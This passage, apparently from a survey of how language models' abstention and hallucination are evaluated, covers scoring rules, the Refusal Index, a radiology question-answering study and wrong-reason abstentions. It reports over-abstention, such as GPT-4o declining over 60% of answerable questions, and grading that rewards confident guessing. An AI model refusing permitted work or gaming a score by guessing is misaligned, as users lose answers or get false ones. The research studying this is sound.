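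SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, has no unanswerable questions in this sense, since each has one undisputed answer. Its grader marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" is thus an over-abstention if world knowledge is the source. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, give the formula for SimpleQA's F-score, the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted ones. It works out as

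F = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

If a model's current F-score is F, one more attempt with probability p of being correct adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, so it raises the expected score when p exceeds F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains on average by guessing whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. The threshold never goes above 50%, and it is lowest for models with the lowest F-scores.

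The creators of SimpleQA also suggested a fixed penalty for incorrect answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopted this idea with a penalty of 1 for Artificial Analysis's own test, which originally had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models work without search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident. The Omniscience index is

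100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions earn 0. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the index equals 100 × [A − H(1 − A)].

When the test came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, which puts its index at about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained, and therefore scored zero, would have ranked fourth.

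The best models now score far above zero, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% right and about 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would rank above Gemini 4 Carbon if each wrong answer subtracted less than about half a point.

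The hallucination rate is a poor measure on its own. A model that always abstains has a rate of zero, and the rate rises when a model replaces an abstention with a correct answer, because the denominator counts only responses that were not correct. These flaws affect the company's overall Intelligence Index, which doesn't use the Omniscience index but gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 has about 22 incorrect answers among 32 responses that were not correct, a rate of 69%. One more correct answer in place of an abstention would add 0.10 points to the Intelligence Index through accuracy and subtract about 0.11 through the hallucination rate.

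Some scores can penalize the same wrong answer more in one model than in another. *KARL* (2026), a method for training models to abstain, uses a reliability score that puts more weight on avoiding incorrect answers when a model answers often, and more weight on correct answers when it abstains often.

### Does accuracy-only grading encourage hallucination?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models' plausible falsehoods originate in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that grading is a main reason why later training doesn't teach the model to say "I don't know" instead.

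In the c = 0 case above, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade responses as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains some hallucination. Developers who optimize their models for such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't change this as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

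They propose changing the main benchmarks and printing the penalty in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. This penalty is the earlier rule solved for c. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. Some school and university entrance exams already work this way. Stating the threshold also makes comparisons fairer. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model and a less cautious one may each be best under some penalty, whereas a model that adjusts to a stated threshold could be best under all of them.

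The mathematics is sound, but the claim that benchmarks shape model behaviour is empirical, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that changing how a benchmark scores responses changes the training reward only if the benchmark doubles as training data. Developers do use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for reinforcement learning, where a response without the matching number earns no reward. The incentive to guess is also weaker for open questions than for multiple choice, because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time with four options but only about once in 365 tries for a birthday.

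Models also guess on tests whose scoring gives them no incentive to. When Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct options, the right response was to write "none", but Qwen3-32B almost never did. The Omniscience instructions tell models that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*. Kalai and colleagues could reply that models carry over a habit of guessing from earlier training. That is plausible, but testing it would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

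*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations. One is a proof that no language model can match the true answer on every possible input. This limits how accurate models can be, but it doesn't explain why they answer instead of abstaining. The other is training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the accounts, arguing that some hallucination is unavoidable and that both benchmarks and reward models that favour confident answers make it more common. Models may also fail to use internal signs that a question is unanswerable, since *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* found such signs in models that answered anyway. Rewarding guesses could have caused that failure, so the two accounts are compatible.

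Kalai and colleagues concede that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are crude categories, which ignore how serious an error is and whether the model hedged. For now, ignoring hedges probably discards little information. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedges were so rare that they barely helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

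At least one mainstream test has changed in roughly the way Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Decision Index v2.1* includes the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks, and adds an option to decline.

### The Refusal Index

All the scores so far change when a model becomes more cautious, even if it is no better at telling which questions it would get wrong. Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index to measure only that ability. For each question, a model has some probability of refusing (their word for abstaining) and some probability of being wrong if it has to answer. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between the two. It is 1 if the questions fall in the same order by both probabilities, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

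A single run doesn't reveal these probabilities, and a refusal leaves no answer to grade. Pan and colleagues therefore test each model twice. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, but it must answer those questions in the second. Every question then falls into one cell of a two-by-two table, based on whether the model first refused it and whether its answer was right.

To estimate the correlation from the table, the method assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to refuse and one for difficulty, linked by a bivariate normal distribution (a "Gaussian copula"). The language model refuses when the first score passes a cutoff and is wrong when the second passes another. The observed refusal and error rates fix the cutoffs. The estimate of the correlation ρ is the value that makes the table most likely, and the index is (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

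For example, suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and would get 500 wrong if it answered them all. If it would get 250 of the refused questions wrong, its refusals are no better than random and the index is 0. If it would get 350 of them wrong, ρ is about 0.59 and the index is about 0.57. If it would get all 500 wrong, the index is 1.

Making a model more cautious should move the refusal cutoff without changing ρ. Pan and colleagues checked this on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. Across five models, the standard deviation of the index averaged 9% of its mean, compared with 22% for the F-score and 19% for attempted accuracy. The index was less stable for Gemma-3-12B, varying by 23%. It also agreed well with a method that takes much more computation, which involves asking each question 100 times and counting the refusals.

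This stability is better evidence for the method than the researchers' finding that a normal distribution fitted better on average than three alternatives. Once the refusal and error rates are fixed, a two-by-two table has only one free number, and ρ can match it exactly, so the table can't show whether the assumed distribution is right.

The index also ranks models less consistently than its stability might suggest. Pan and colleagues compared rankings across eight test settings, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.25 for random rankings. The Refusal Index scored 0.47 and the F-score 0.90. They attribute the F-score's consistency mostly to accuracy and refusal rates, which are stable. After they removed the effects of both, the Refusal Index had a modest advantage, scoring 0.49 to the F-score's 0.39.

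The index deliberately leaves out how much a model knows and how often it refuses, so a model that declines 5% of questions can have the same value as one that declines half. The index also contains no penalty, so a developer still has to decide how sure a model should be before it answers.

The index doesn't work on unanswerable questions alone, because every forced answer is wrong, which leaves no variation in error for refusals to correlate with. Pan and colleagues therefore mixed questions whose supporting text had been removed with an equal number of answerable questions about Wikipedia facts. The average index for five models was 0.32 on this mix and 0.48 on the Wikipedia questions alone. The drop shows that the models' refusals matched their errors less well, but the index alone can't show whether they gave more false answers or declined more questions that they would have got right.

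## Finding which decision changed between two prompts or models

When a new prompt changes a model's score, the model may be finding better answers or just answering more or fewer questions. Averages can't show which, because the model answers a different set of questions under each prompt. Sinha and McDonald therefore compared the two runs question by question in their October 2026 study of radiology reports.

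Their questions come from *RadQA* (Soni, Gudala and colleagues, 2022), a dataset in which physicians wrote the questions without seeing the reports. Physicians then marked the shortest passages that answered each question, or marked the question unanswerable. In one report, the answer to "Are there any infiltrates in the lung?" is "diffuse bilateral pulmonary opacities", although neither "infiltrates" nor "lung" appears in that report.

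Deciding whether a report answers a question takes medical knowledge, and the physicians sometimes disagreed. Soni and colleagues reviewed 100 questions on which two annotators gave different responses. In 27 of them, one annotator marked an answer and the other marked none. The error rates below measure agreement with these imperfect labels. No radiologist checked whether a false answer would have misled a doctor.

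Sinha and McDonald gave 13 models from six developers the 614 test questions, which cover 104 reports and include 154 unanswerable questions. Each model had to copy the shortest passage that answered the question or mark the question unanswerable. As in SQuAD 2.0, a correct abstention scored 1, a wrong decision about whether to answer scored 0, and every other response was scored by word-overlap F1.

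### Similar F1, different false-answer rates

Without examples in the prompt, 11 of the 13 models had similar F1 scores, between 0.669 and 0.738, but their false-answer rates ranged from 11.7% to 26.0% (18 to 40 of the 154 unanswerable questions).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.717 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.710, but their false-answer rates were 11.7% and 22.7%. Sonnet gave 17 fewer false answers, which earned it 17 more points on the unanswerable questions. However, it declined 59 answerable questions while Maverick declined 28, and the published scores imply that Sonnet earned about 13 fewer points on the answerable questions overall. Its net lead of about 4 points over 614 questions accounts for the 0.007 difference in score.

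There are only 154 unanswerable questions, so small differences in the false-answer rate could be due to chance. Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout had significantly higher rates than Sonnet 4.5, and the other nine models did not.

Across all 13 models, a higher F1 went with a lower false-answer rate (correlation −0.59), but largely because F1 includes credit for correct abstentions. When Sinha and McDonald computed F1 on the answerable questions alone, the correlation shrank to −0.28, which could easily be chance. They also compared reports within each model, using the 52 reports that had both answerable and unanswerable questions. A model that copied answers accurately from a report was no less likely to give false answers about it. This second test is weak because these reports had only about four answerable questions each.

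### Splitting a change in F1

Suppose a model answers the same n questions under prompt A and prompt B. For each question, subtract its score under A from its score under B and call the difference d. Then put the answerable questions that the model answered both times in one group and all the other questions in a second group. Add up the differences in each group and divide both sums by n:

change in F1 = (sum of d over answerable questions answered both times) / n + (sum of d over all other questions) / n

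The first part, the extraction term, reflects better or worse answers where the decision to answer stayed the same. The second part, the answerability shift, covers answerable questions that the model newly declined or newly answered, and unanswerable questions on which it switched between abstaining and giving a false answer. It also includes questions on which the model abstained both times, but these contribute zero.

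Here is an invented example with five questions.

| Question | Score under A | Score under B | d | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, answerable | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | Extraction |
| 2, answerable | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | Extraction |
| 3, answerable | 0.2 | 0 (over-abstention) | −0.2 | Answerability shift |
| 4, unanswerable | 0 (false answer) | 1 (abstention) | +1.0 | Answerability shift |
| 5, unanswerable | 1 (abstention) | 1 (abstention) | 0 | Answerability shift |

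F1 rises from 2.8/5 = 0.56 to 3.4/5 = 0.68, a gain of 0.12. The extraction term contributes −0.2/5 = −0.04 and the answerability shift contributes +0.8/5 = +0.16. So the model's answers got slightly worse, and the whole gain came from abstaining more.

The average score on attempted questions rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the model no longer answers the question it scored lowest on, even though its other two answers got worse. The HasAns score falls from 0.60 to 0.47. Half of that fall comes from the two worse answers and half from the dropped one.

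The answerability shift is a net figure, so it can be close to zero even if many decisions changed. If a model stops giving ten perfect answers and ten false ones, the shift is zero, so it helps to count the changes in each direction. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) does this for unanswerable questions about images, reporting both the answers that became refusals under a second prompt and the refusals that became answers.

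The size of the shift also depends on the quality of the answers. Withdrawing an answer lowers the score by anywhere from almost nothing for a poor answer to a full point for a perfect one.

The same arithmetic can compare two models, or one model before and after training, as long as both were given the same questions. The extraction term covers only the questions that both answered, so skipping hard questions doesn't make either model look better at extraction.

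### Adding an unanswerable example

Sinha and McDonald tested four prompts, each adding one worked example (a "demonstration") to the previous prompt. The unanswerable example came last. Its question is about gallbladder stones, but its report describes a bile duct stone in a patient with no gallbladder. The table gives averages over the 13 models.

| Examples in the prompt | F1 | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate |
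|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.692 | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| One answerable | 0.698 | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| Two answerable | 0.706 | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Two answerable, one unanswerable | 0.693 | 14.3% | 14.2% |

The unanswerable example lowered F1 by 0.0126 on average, and F1 fell in 12 of the 13 models. The extraction term was +0.0001 and the answerability shift was −0.0127, so the models copied answers as accurately as before but declined more questions.

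According to the published counts, the loss came from new abstentions on answerable questions. The 13 models gave 7,982 responses to each prompt. After the unanswerable example, they newly abstained on 272 answerable questions. Their earlier answers to these had an average F1 of 0.701, so they lost about 191 points by withdrawing them. The models also dropped 73 false answers and gave 18 new ones, for a net gain of 55 points. They gained about 34 more points by answering about 50 answerable questions that they had declined before. The net loss was about 100 points, or 0.0127 per response.

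The loss reflects the mix of questions, only a quarter of which were unanswerable. By the same counts, F1 would have stayed level if about 49% had been unanswerable, which is the share in the SQuAD 2.0 test set.

Llama 4 Scout accounts for 34 of the net reduction of 55 false answers. Its false-answer rate had risen from 26.0% to 40.3% after the first answerable example, and the unanswerable example lowered it from 34.4% to 12.3%. The other 12 models together gave only 21 fewer false answers, while over-abstaining roughly 160 more times. Claude Haiku 4.5's false-answer rate stayed at 10.4%, while its over-abstention rate rose from 16.3% to 18.9%.

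These findings all depend on a single unanswerable example, and a different one might have worked better. It was also the third example in the prompt, so we can't tell whether its effect came from being unanswerable or from adding one more example of any kind. Sinha and McDonald suggest testing several unanswerable examples, from near misses like this one to questions about something the report never mentions, against equal numbers of answerable ones.

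### Which answers the new abstentions removed

To find out whether the new abstentions replaced good or bad answers, Sinha and McDonald compared a model's earlier F1 on the answerable questions it newly declined with its earlier F1 on the questions it still answered. If the declined questions had clearly lower scores, the new abstentions were selective and removed mostly weak answers.

The 272 answers that the models replaced with abstentions after the unanswerable example were not detectably worse than the answers they kept. The average F1 was 0.701 for the withdrawn answers and 0.745 for the kept ones. After adjustment for differences between models, the gap was 0.035, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. About three-quarters of the withdrawn answers, roughly 207, had an F1 of at least 0.5, so the models gave up nearly four reasonably good answers for each of the net 55 false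 answers they avoided.

"Reasonably good" is a loose standard, though. If the report's answer is "no pleural effusion", a model that returns "pleural effusion" gets an F1 of 0.8 despite stating the opposite finding. Losing some of the 207 answers may therefore have done no harm.

The test also covers only answerable questions, so it understates how well the new abstentions were targeted. Without the unanswerable example, the models gave about 342 false answers and about 5,350 answers to answerable questions. With it, they dropped 21% of the false answers but only 5% of the answers to answerable questions. Most of the new abstentions still fell on answerable questions, because the models had given almost 16 times as many answers to those.

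Ministral 3 14B did abstain selectively after the two answerable examples. It newly declined 22 answerable questions on which its earlier answers had an average F1 of 0.083, compared with 0.676 for the answers it kept. Llama 4 Maverick instead withdrew answers that were better than its average.

When there is no earlier answer to look up, researchers can force the model to give one. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three models logic questions whose answer was always true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The researchers then removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, and the models got about 66% right.

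Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions came from a bias rather than inability. The accuracy figure supports a weaker conclusion, because guessing alone would get 50% right. A model that knew the answer to a third of these questions and guessed the rest would score about 66%. The models also averaged 79% on the full set of questions without the "Unknown" option, so they had abstained more on questions they found hard. Stronger evidence for a bias is that when a random word such as "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", the models chose it almost as often.

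### Answerable examples and the choice of metric

Sinha and McDonald could not determine how the two answerable examples helped. Together, the examples raised F1 by 0.0136, with 0.0048 coming from extraction and 0.0087 from answerability shift. This suggests the examples mainly changed which questions the models answered.

A second metric, RadGraph F1, suggests otherwise. It compares the clinical entities in two passages, and the relations between them, instead of their words. The examples raised this score by 0.0235, and 73% of the gain came from extraction. The extraction term was positive in all 13 models and significant in six.

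The models' decisions to answer or abstain are the same under both metrics, so the metrics disagree because they score the answers differently. Word overlap penalizes a model for copying a few words too many or too few, while RadGraph F1 is less sensitive to where a passage begins and ends. Researchers have checked RadGraph F1 against radiologists' judgments only on full reports, not on short passages, so it is unclear which metric to trust here. The result for the unanswerable example does not have this problem, because answerability shift accounted for 0.0093 of the 0.0101 drop in RadGraph F1.

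### Examples in other studies

In other experiments, examples increased abstention in some models but not all. Liang and colleagues put five examples, one of them unanswerable, in the prompts of three Qwen2.5 models and compared the results with those from a prompt without examples. In the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 59.2% and over-abstention from 18.8% to 23.2%. This is a much better trade-off than in the radiology study, but the model had a lot of room to improve. In the 32-billion-parameter model, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 56.9% to 66.2% and over-abstention from 11.5% to 15.0%.

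The 7-billion-parameter model abstained about as often as before on both kinds of question, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 62.4% to 58.8%. Almost all of this loss came from wrong answers, as its accuracy on the answerable questions it attempted dropped from 71.5% to about 67%. Examples can therefore also make a model's answers worse, which did not happen when Sinha and McDonald added their unanswerable example.

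Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, used questions about facts that change over time, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967 (nobody, because she had divorced in 1965). They compared four prompts on one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The prompt with negative examples produced the largest increases in both correct abstentions and over-abstentions.

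In contrast, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that examples barely changed how often models abstained on multiple-choice medical questions. Each question listed abstaining as an option, but that alone can't explain the difference, because the radiology prompts also told models they could mark a question unanswerable. The choice of examples may matter more, since Machcha and colleagues picked the ones most similar to each test question rather than ones meant to demonstrate abstention.

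### The consensus gate

If an example in the prompt makes models decline good and bad answers almost alike, a better signal for when to abstain has to come from elsewhere. Sinha and McDonald used the other models. For each answer, their consensus gate counts how many of the other 12 models also answered the question, and replaces the answer with an abstention if the count is below a threshold t. The gate does not use the content of the other models' answers. It never changes an answer that it keeps, so the extraction term is always zero. Because it can only remove answers, it can lower the false-answer rate but never the over-abstention rate.

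To choose t, Sinha and McDonald randomly split the 104 reports in half, found the threshold that gave each model its highest F1 on one half, and measured the effect on the other. They repeated this for 200 splits. When they used one threshold for all models, the most common choice was 4, which kept an answer if at least a third of the other models had also answered.

Without examples in the prompt, the gate lowered the average false-answer rate by 4.0 points and raised over-abstention by 1.0 point. F1 rose by 0.005, which could be due to chance. The models that gave the most false answers improved the most, with the false-answer rate falling by 14.4 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 9.9 points for Llama 4 Scout.

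The gate had a much better tradeoff than the unanswerable example. When added to the prompt with two answerable examples, the gate removed about five false answers per model and added about four over-abstentions, while the unanswerable example removed about four false answers and added about 17 over-abstentions. When Sinha and McDonald added the gate to the prompt that already had the unanswerable example, the false-answer rate fell by only another 1.1 points.

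A hospital that considers false answers worse than over-abstentions could set the threshold higher than the one that maximizes F1. It would need its own reports to do so, because Sinha and McDonald tuned and tested the gate on a single dataset from one institution. The gate also requires 13 model calls per question. Using one partner model takes fewer calls, but in the median pairing it lowered F1 by 0.013, about as much as the unanswerable example did.

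## Abstentions that give the wrong reason

The consensus gate gives no reason when it replaces an answer with an abstention, and the scoring in the radiology study did not require one. Other evaluations require the model to explain what is wrong with the question. A model can then correctly identify a question as unanswerable but give the wrong reason.

Liang and colleagues give an example in which a positive number x satisfies cos(arctan(x)) = x and the task is to find x² + y. The question has no answer because the problem never defines y. A model that replies "I don't know" has identified the flaw if it then asks for y, but not if it asks for more information about x, because the equation already fixes x² at about 0.618.

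### How evaluations check the reason

Many evaluations do not check the reason a model gives for abstaining. The AI judge that Kirichenko and colleagues used decides only whether a response abstains, so a bare "I don't know" counts as much as an explanation of the flaw in the question. Liang and colleagues could not score reasons on Abstain-QA or SelfAware because neither dataset includes reference reasons.

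Yoon and colleagues created reference reasons together with their questions. They took a true description of a video, such as "police officer looking at pedestrians", and replaced one element with another of the same category. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a question about the altered scene and explained why the real video could not answer it. Reviewers checked the 300 test questions by hand. During testing, GPT-4o judged whether a model's stated reason agreed with the reference.

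Other researchers have the model pick its reason from a fixed list. A program can check the choice without interpreting free text, but the model may have to choose between two reasons that are both true.

### Wrong reasons in the video study

Yoon and colleagues' accuracy score counts an abstention on an unanswerable question as correct only if its reason matches the reference. An abstention with the wrong reason, such as "I can't tell, because the cat is too far away," therefore scores 0, the same as the answer "A Siamese." Their discretion score is the share of unanswerable questions answered by the base model on which the aligned model abstains, whatever reason it gives.

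The published tables don't list wrong-reason abstentions, but we can calculate their share for VLM-RLAIF, one of the video models. Its base version almost never abstained, so the discretion score is effectively the share of all unanswerable questions on which the aligned version abstained. Subtracting the share on which it abstained and gave the right reason leaves the share on which it abstained but gave a wrong one.

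After SFT, discretion was 0.67 and mean accuracy across the three types of unanswerable question was about 0.56, so the model abstained but gave the wrong reason on about 11% of unanswerable questions. After DPO, the figures were 0.64 and 0.55, so the share was 9%. Rounding in the tables could shift either result by about a point. Roughly one in six or seven abstentions gave the wrong reason. Counting these abstentions as correct would raise each version's overall accuracy by about 5 points, since half of the test questions are unanswerable.

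The same subtraction gives 24% for the SFT version of Video-LLaVA, but its published figures are inconsistent. The study's overall alignment score should be the average of three other scores, one of which is discretion. For this version the average is 0.57, but the table lists 0.66. At least one figure must be wrong, and the table doesn't show which.

Accuracy also varied with what was wrong with the question. Each type had 100 test questions.

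| Model and training | Object | Relation | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, SFT | 46% | 51% | 30% |
| Video-LLaVA, DPO | 45% | 49% | 33% |
| VLM-RLAIF, SFT | 63% | 69% | 35% |
| VLM-RLAIF, DPO | 60% | 63% | 42% |

An object question asks about something that is not in the video, and a relation question asks about things that are there but aren't related the way it assumes. An attribute question misdescribes something that is there, such as by asking what the man in the red jacket is holding when his jacket is blue. Attribute questions were the hardest for both models. They came from a different video collection than the other two types, which may have contributed. A shortage of attribute examples doesn't explain the difficulty, because Yoon and colleagues trained on equal numbers of each type.

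The models may have scored low on attribute questions because they gave the wrong reason for abstaining, not because they answered more often. After SFT, VLM-RLAIF gave the wrong reason in about 34 abstentions. If all of these were on attribute questions, it would have abstained on 69 of those 100 questions, at least as many as for the other types. That extreme is unlikely, but the model may have been worse at identifying the flaw in a question than at detecting that there was one.

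Among relation questions, Video-LLaVA did better on actions such as walking (56% to 61%) than on static relations such as standing (35% to 43%). VLM-RLAIF showed no consistent difference.

### Clarification rates

Liang and colleagues report two measures of how often a model correctly identifies what is missing or wrong in an unanswerable question when it abstains. The clarification rate is the share of all unanswerable questions on which the model does this, and the conditional clarification rate is the share of its abstentions on those questions. The table gives both for their test set, Abstain-Test. The last column subtracts the clarification rate from the abstention rate, which gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains without correctly identifying the problem.

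| Model | Abstention rate | Clarification rate | Conditional clarification rate | Wrong or missing reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 6.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.9% | 30.7% | 54.0% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4% | 50.1% | 85.8% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 89.1% | 5.7% |
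| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 80.9% | 13.0% |

Qwen2.5 7B abstained almost as often as DeepSeek-R1 but rarely gave the right reason. Much of this gap probably reflects how the model replied rather than what it understood. The five worked examples mentioned earlier barely changed how often it abstained but raised its clarification rate from 2.3% to 36.7%, or 80% of its abstentions. Five examples can hardly have taught the model to find flaws in unfamiliar questions, so they more likely showed it that it should state the flaw and where to state it.

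DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference reasons, and this may favour its own score and that of Abstain-R1, which learned from DeepSeek-V3's explanations. Any such advantage was not reliable, since DeepSeek-V3 abstained on 72% of the biology questions but gave a reason that matched the reference on only 4%.

How often Abstain-R1 gave the right reason also varied by subject. It abstained on 68.6% of the unanswerable mathematics questions and gave the right reason on 61.8%. In fact-checking, it abstained on 73.0% but gave the right reason on only 35.0%. One fact-checking question was "Which one can we get from an apple tree? Banana or orange?" Asking for a missing quantity, which is often the right response in mathematics, would not help with this question.

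### Reasoning models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. One of the two test sets, SUM, has 284 unanswerable mathematics problems, made by methods such as deleting a key fact. They report an abstention rate and a "reason accuracy", both as shares of all unanswerable questions, so the difference is again the share on which the model abstained but gave a wrong reason or none.

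Qwen3-14B abstained on 54.2% of the SUM problems and gave the right reason on 48.2%. The weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstained on 16.9% and gave the right reason on 14.4%. All five models gave the right reason in 85% to 92% of their abstentions, so their main error was failing to abstain. The judge accepted partly complete reasons, which made the grading fairly lenient.

Liu and colleagues then tried to make the models abstain more. They used a small classifier to monitor each model's internal activations while the model reasoned. When the classifier indicated that the question was probably unanswerable, the system inserted an instruction to stop if the reasoning depended on missing information. On SUM, this raised Qwen3-14B's abstention rate to 78.2% and its reason accuracy to 69.0%.

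After the intervention, the share of abstentions with the right reason fell in eight of the ten combinations of model and test set. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on SUM, it fell from 92% to 84%, and abstentions with wrong or missing reasons rose from about 2% to 12% of all unanswerable questions. This happened even though the inserted instruction named likely flaws, such as undefined operations and missing values. Liu and colleagues suggest that the intervention also improved the models' reasoning, because abstentions and reason accuracy rose together. But reason accuracy would rise with more abstentions even if the explanations were no better.

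### Choosing a reason from a list

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and their source texts to introduce one of six flaws, including ambiguity, contradiction and missing information. An abstention counted as correct only if the model also identified the right flaw. With one source document, Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the leading models tested, answering correctly on 73.0% of the questions that called for abstention. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.1%.

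GPT-4o failed to abstain on only 4.3% of the flawed single-document questions, but it identified the right flaw just 54.1% of the time. It also declined to answer over 60% of the answerable questions. A model that abstains on almost everything will have a low false-answer rate, because it will abstain on the flawed questions whether or not it has found the flaw. Checking the reasons it gives can expose this indiscriminate caution.

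Models often chose "missing information" when the reference answer was a different flaw. Some of these errors are debatable. For example, if a text gives two people's salaries and the question asks for a city's average income, the reference answer is that the text has the wrong level of detail, but the information needed for the average is also missing.

Ren and colleagues distinguish only two reasons for abstaining, a flaw in the question or a limit of the model, and they describe models mistaking each for the other. One problem says that Marissa makes three-quarters as many pounds of chocolates in an hour as Ruiz makes in two, and asks how much they make together in a 12-hour day. It never says how much either of them makes, but models often attributed the difficulty to their own inability to work out the values. Another question asks which joke someone removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon"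 page on a leap day before 2008. It has an answer, but models that didn't know the answer frequently called the question vague or unverifiable.

The reason can matter for answerable questions too, if the evaluation tests what the model itself knows. Ren and colleagues measured an F1 of 72.0% for Gemini 3 Flash on recognizing flawed questions that required knowledge, but only 29.0% on recognizing its own limits. The second score falls both when a model makes up an answer and when it wrongly calls the question flawed, so it doesn't measure only wrong reasons for abstaining.

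### Is a wrong-reason abstention half right?

Yoon and colleagues score wrong-reason abstentions in three different ways. Such an abstention earns no credit for accuracy, full credit for discretion, and 2 points out of 5 on the scale they gave to human raters. On that scale, an invented answer earns 0 or 1, and an abstention with a partly correct reason earns 3.

The credit given for abstaining with a wrong or missing reason can change which model scores higher. On Abstain-Test, Qwen2.5 32B abstained more often than DeepSeek-R1 but gave the right reason less often. If an abstention with the right reason earns 1 point, Qwen2.5 32B scores higher on the unanswerable questions only if one with a wrong or missing reason earns more than about 0.77. At half a point, Qwen2.5 32B scores 44% and DeepSeek-R1 scores 49%.

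Full credit for an abstention with the wrong reason makes sense when nobody uses the reason. For example, a program that copies facts from documents into a database only has to leave a field blank when the model abstains.

If the reason determines what the system does next, half credit is often too generous. A system that wrongly treats the "Dragon" question as vague will ask the user to clarify it when it should search for the answer. A system that attributes its failure on the chocolate problem to its own limits may call a calculator, which cannot supply the missing quantity. These mistakes waste a step, but that is usually better than acting on an invented answer.

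A false reason can do more harm than a missing one, because it is itself a claim about the source. If a video has no cat, the reply "The cat is too far away" wrongly implies that it does. For a user who wanted to know whether the video shows a cat, that reply is as bad as a false answer. "I can't tell" alone makes no such claim, so evaluations should count missing reasons separately from false ones.

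Partial credit for abstaining can teach a model to abstain without teaching it to explain why. Liang and colleagues gave 0.3 points for abstaining on an unanswerable question with a wrong clarification and 1 point for abstaining with a correct one. When they skipped the supervised fine-tuning stage that first showed the model good explanations, the model learned to abstain on 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but gave the right reason on only 8.5%. It rarely produced an explanation that earned the full point, so it had little opportunity to learn from that part of the reward.

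Which wrong reason the model gives can also matter. Ren and colleagues' reward gives a model 0 for wrongly citing its own limits and −1 for wrongly faulting the question, the same score as for an invented answer.

Asking for a reason doesn't seem to make models abstain more or less. Ren and colleagues compared a prompt that allowed a plain "I don't know" with one that required the model to choose between the two reasons. On a set of questions that normally require web search, each of the two models tested abstained about equally often under both prompts. So an evaluation can probably collect reasons without distorting its count of abstentions.

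## How labels and graders distort the error counts

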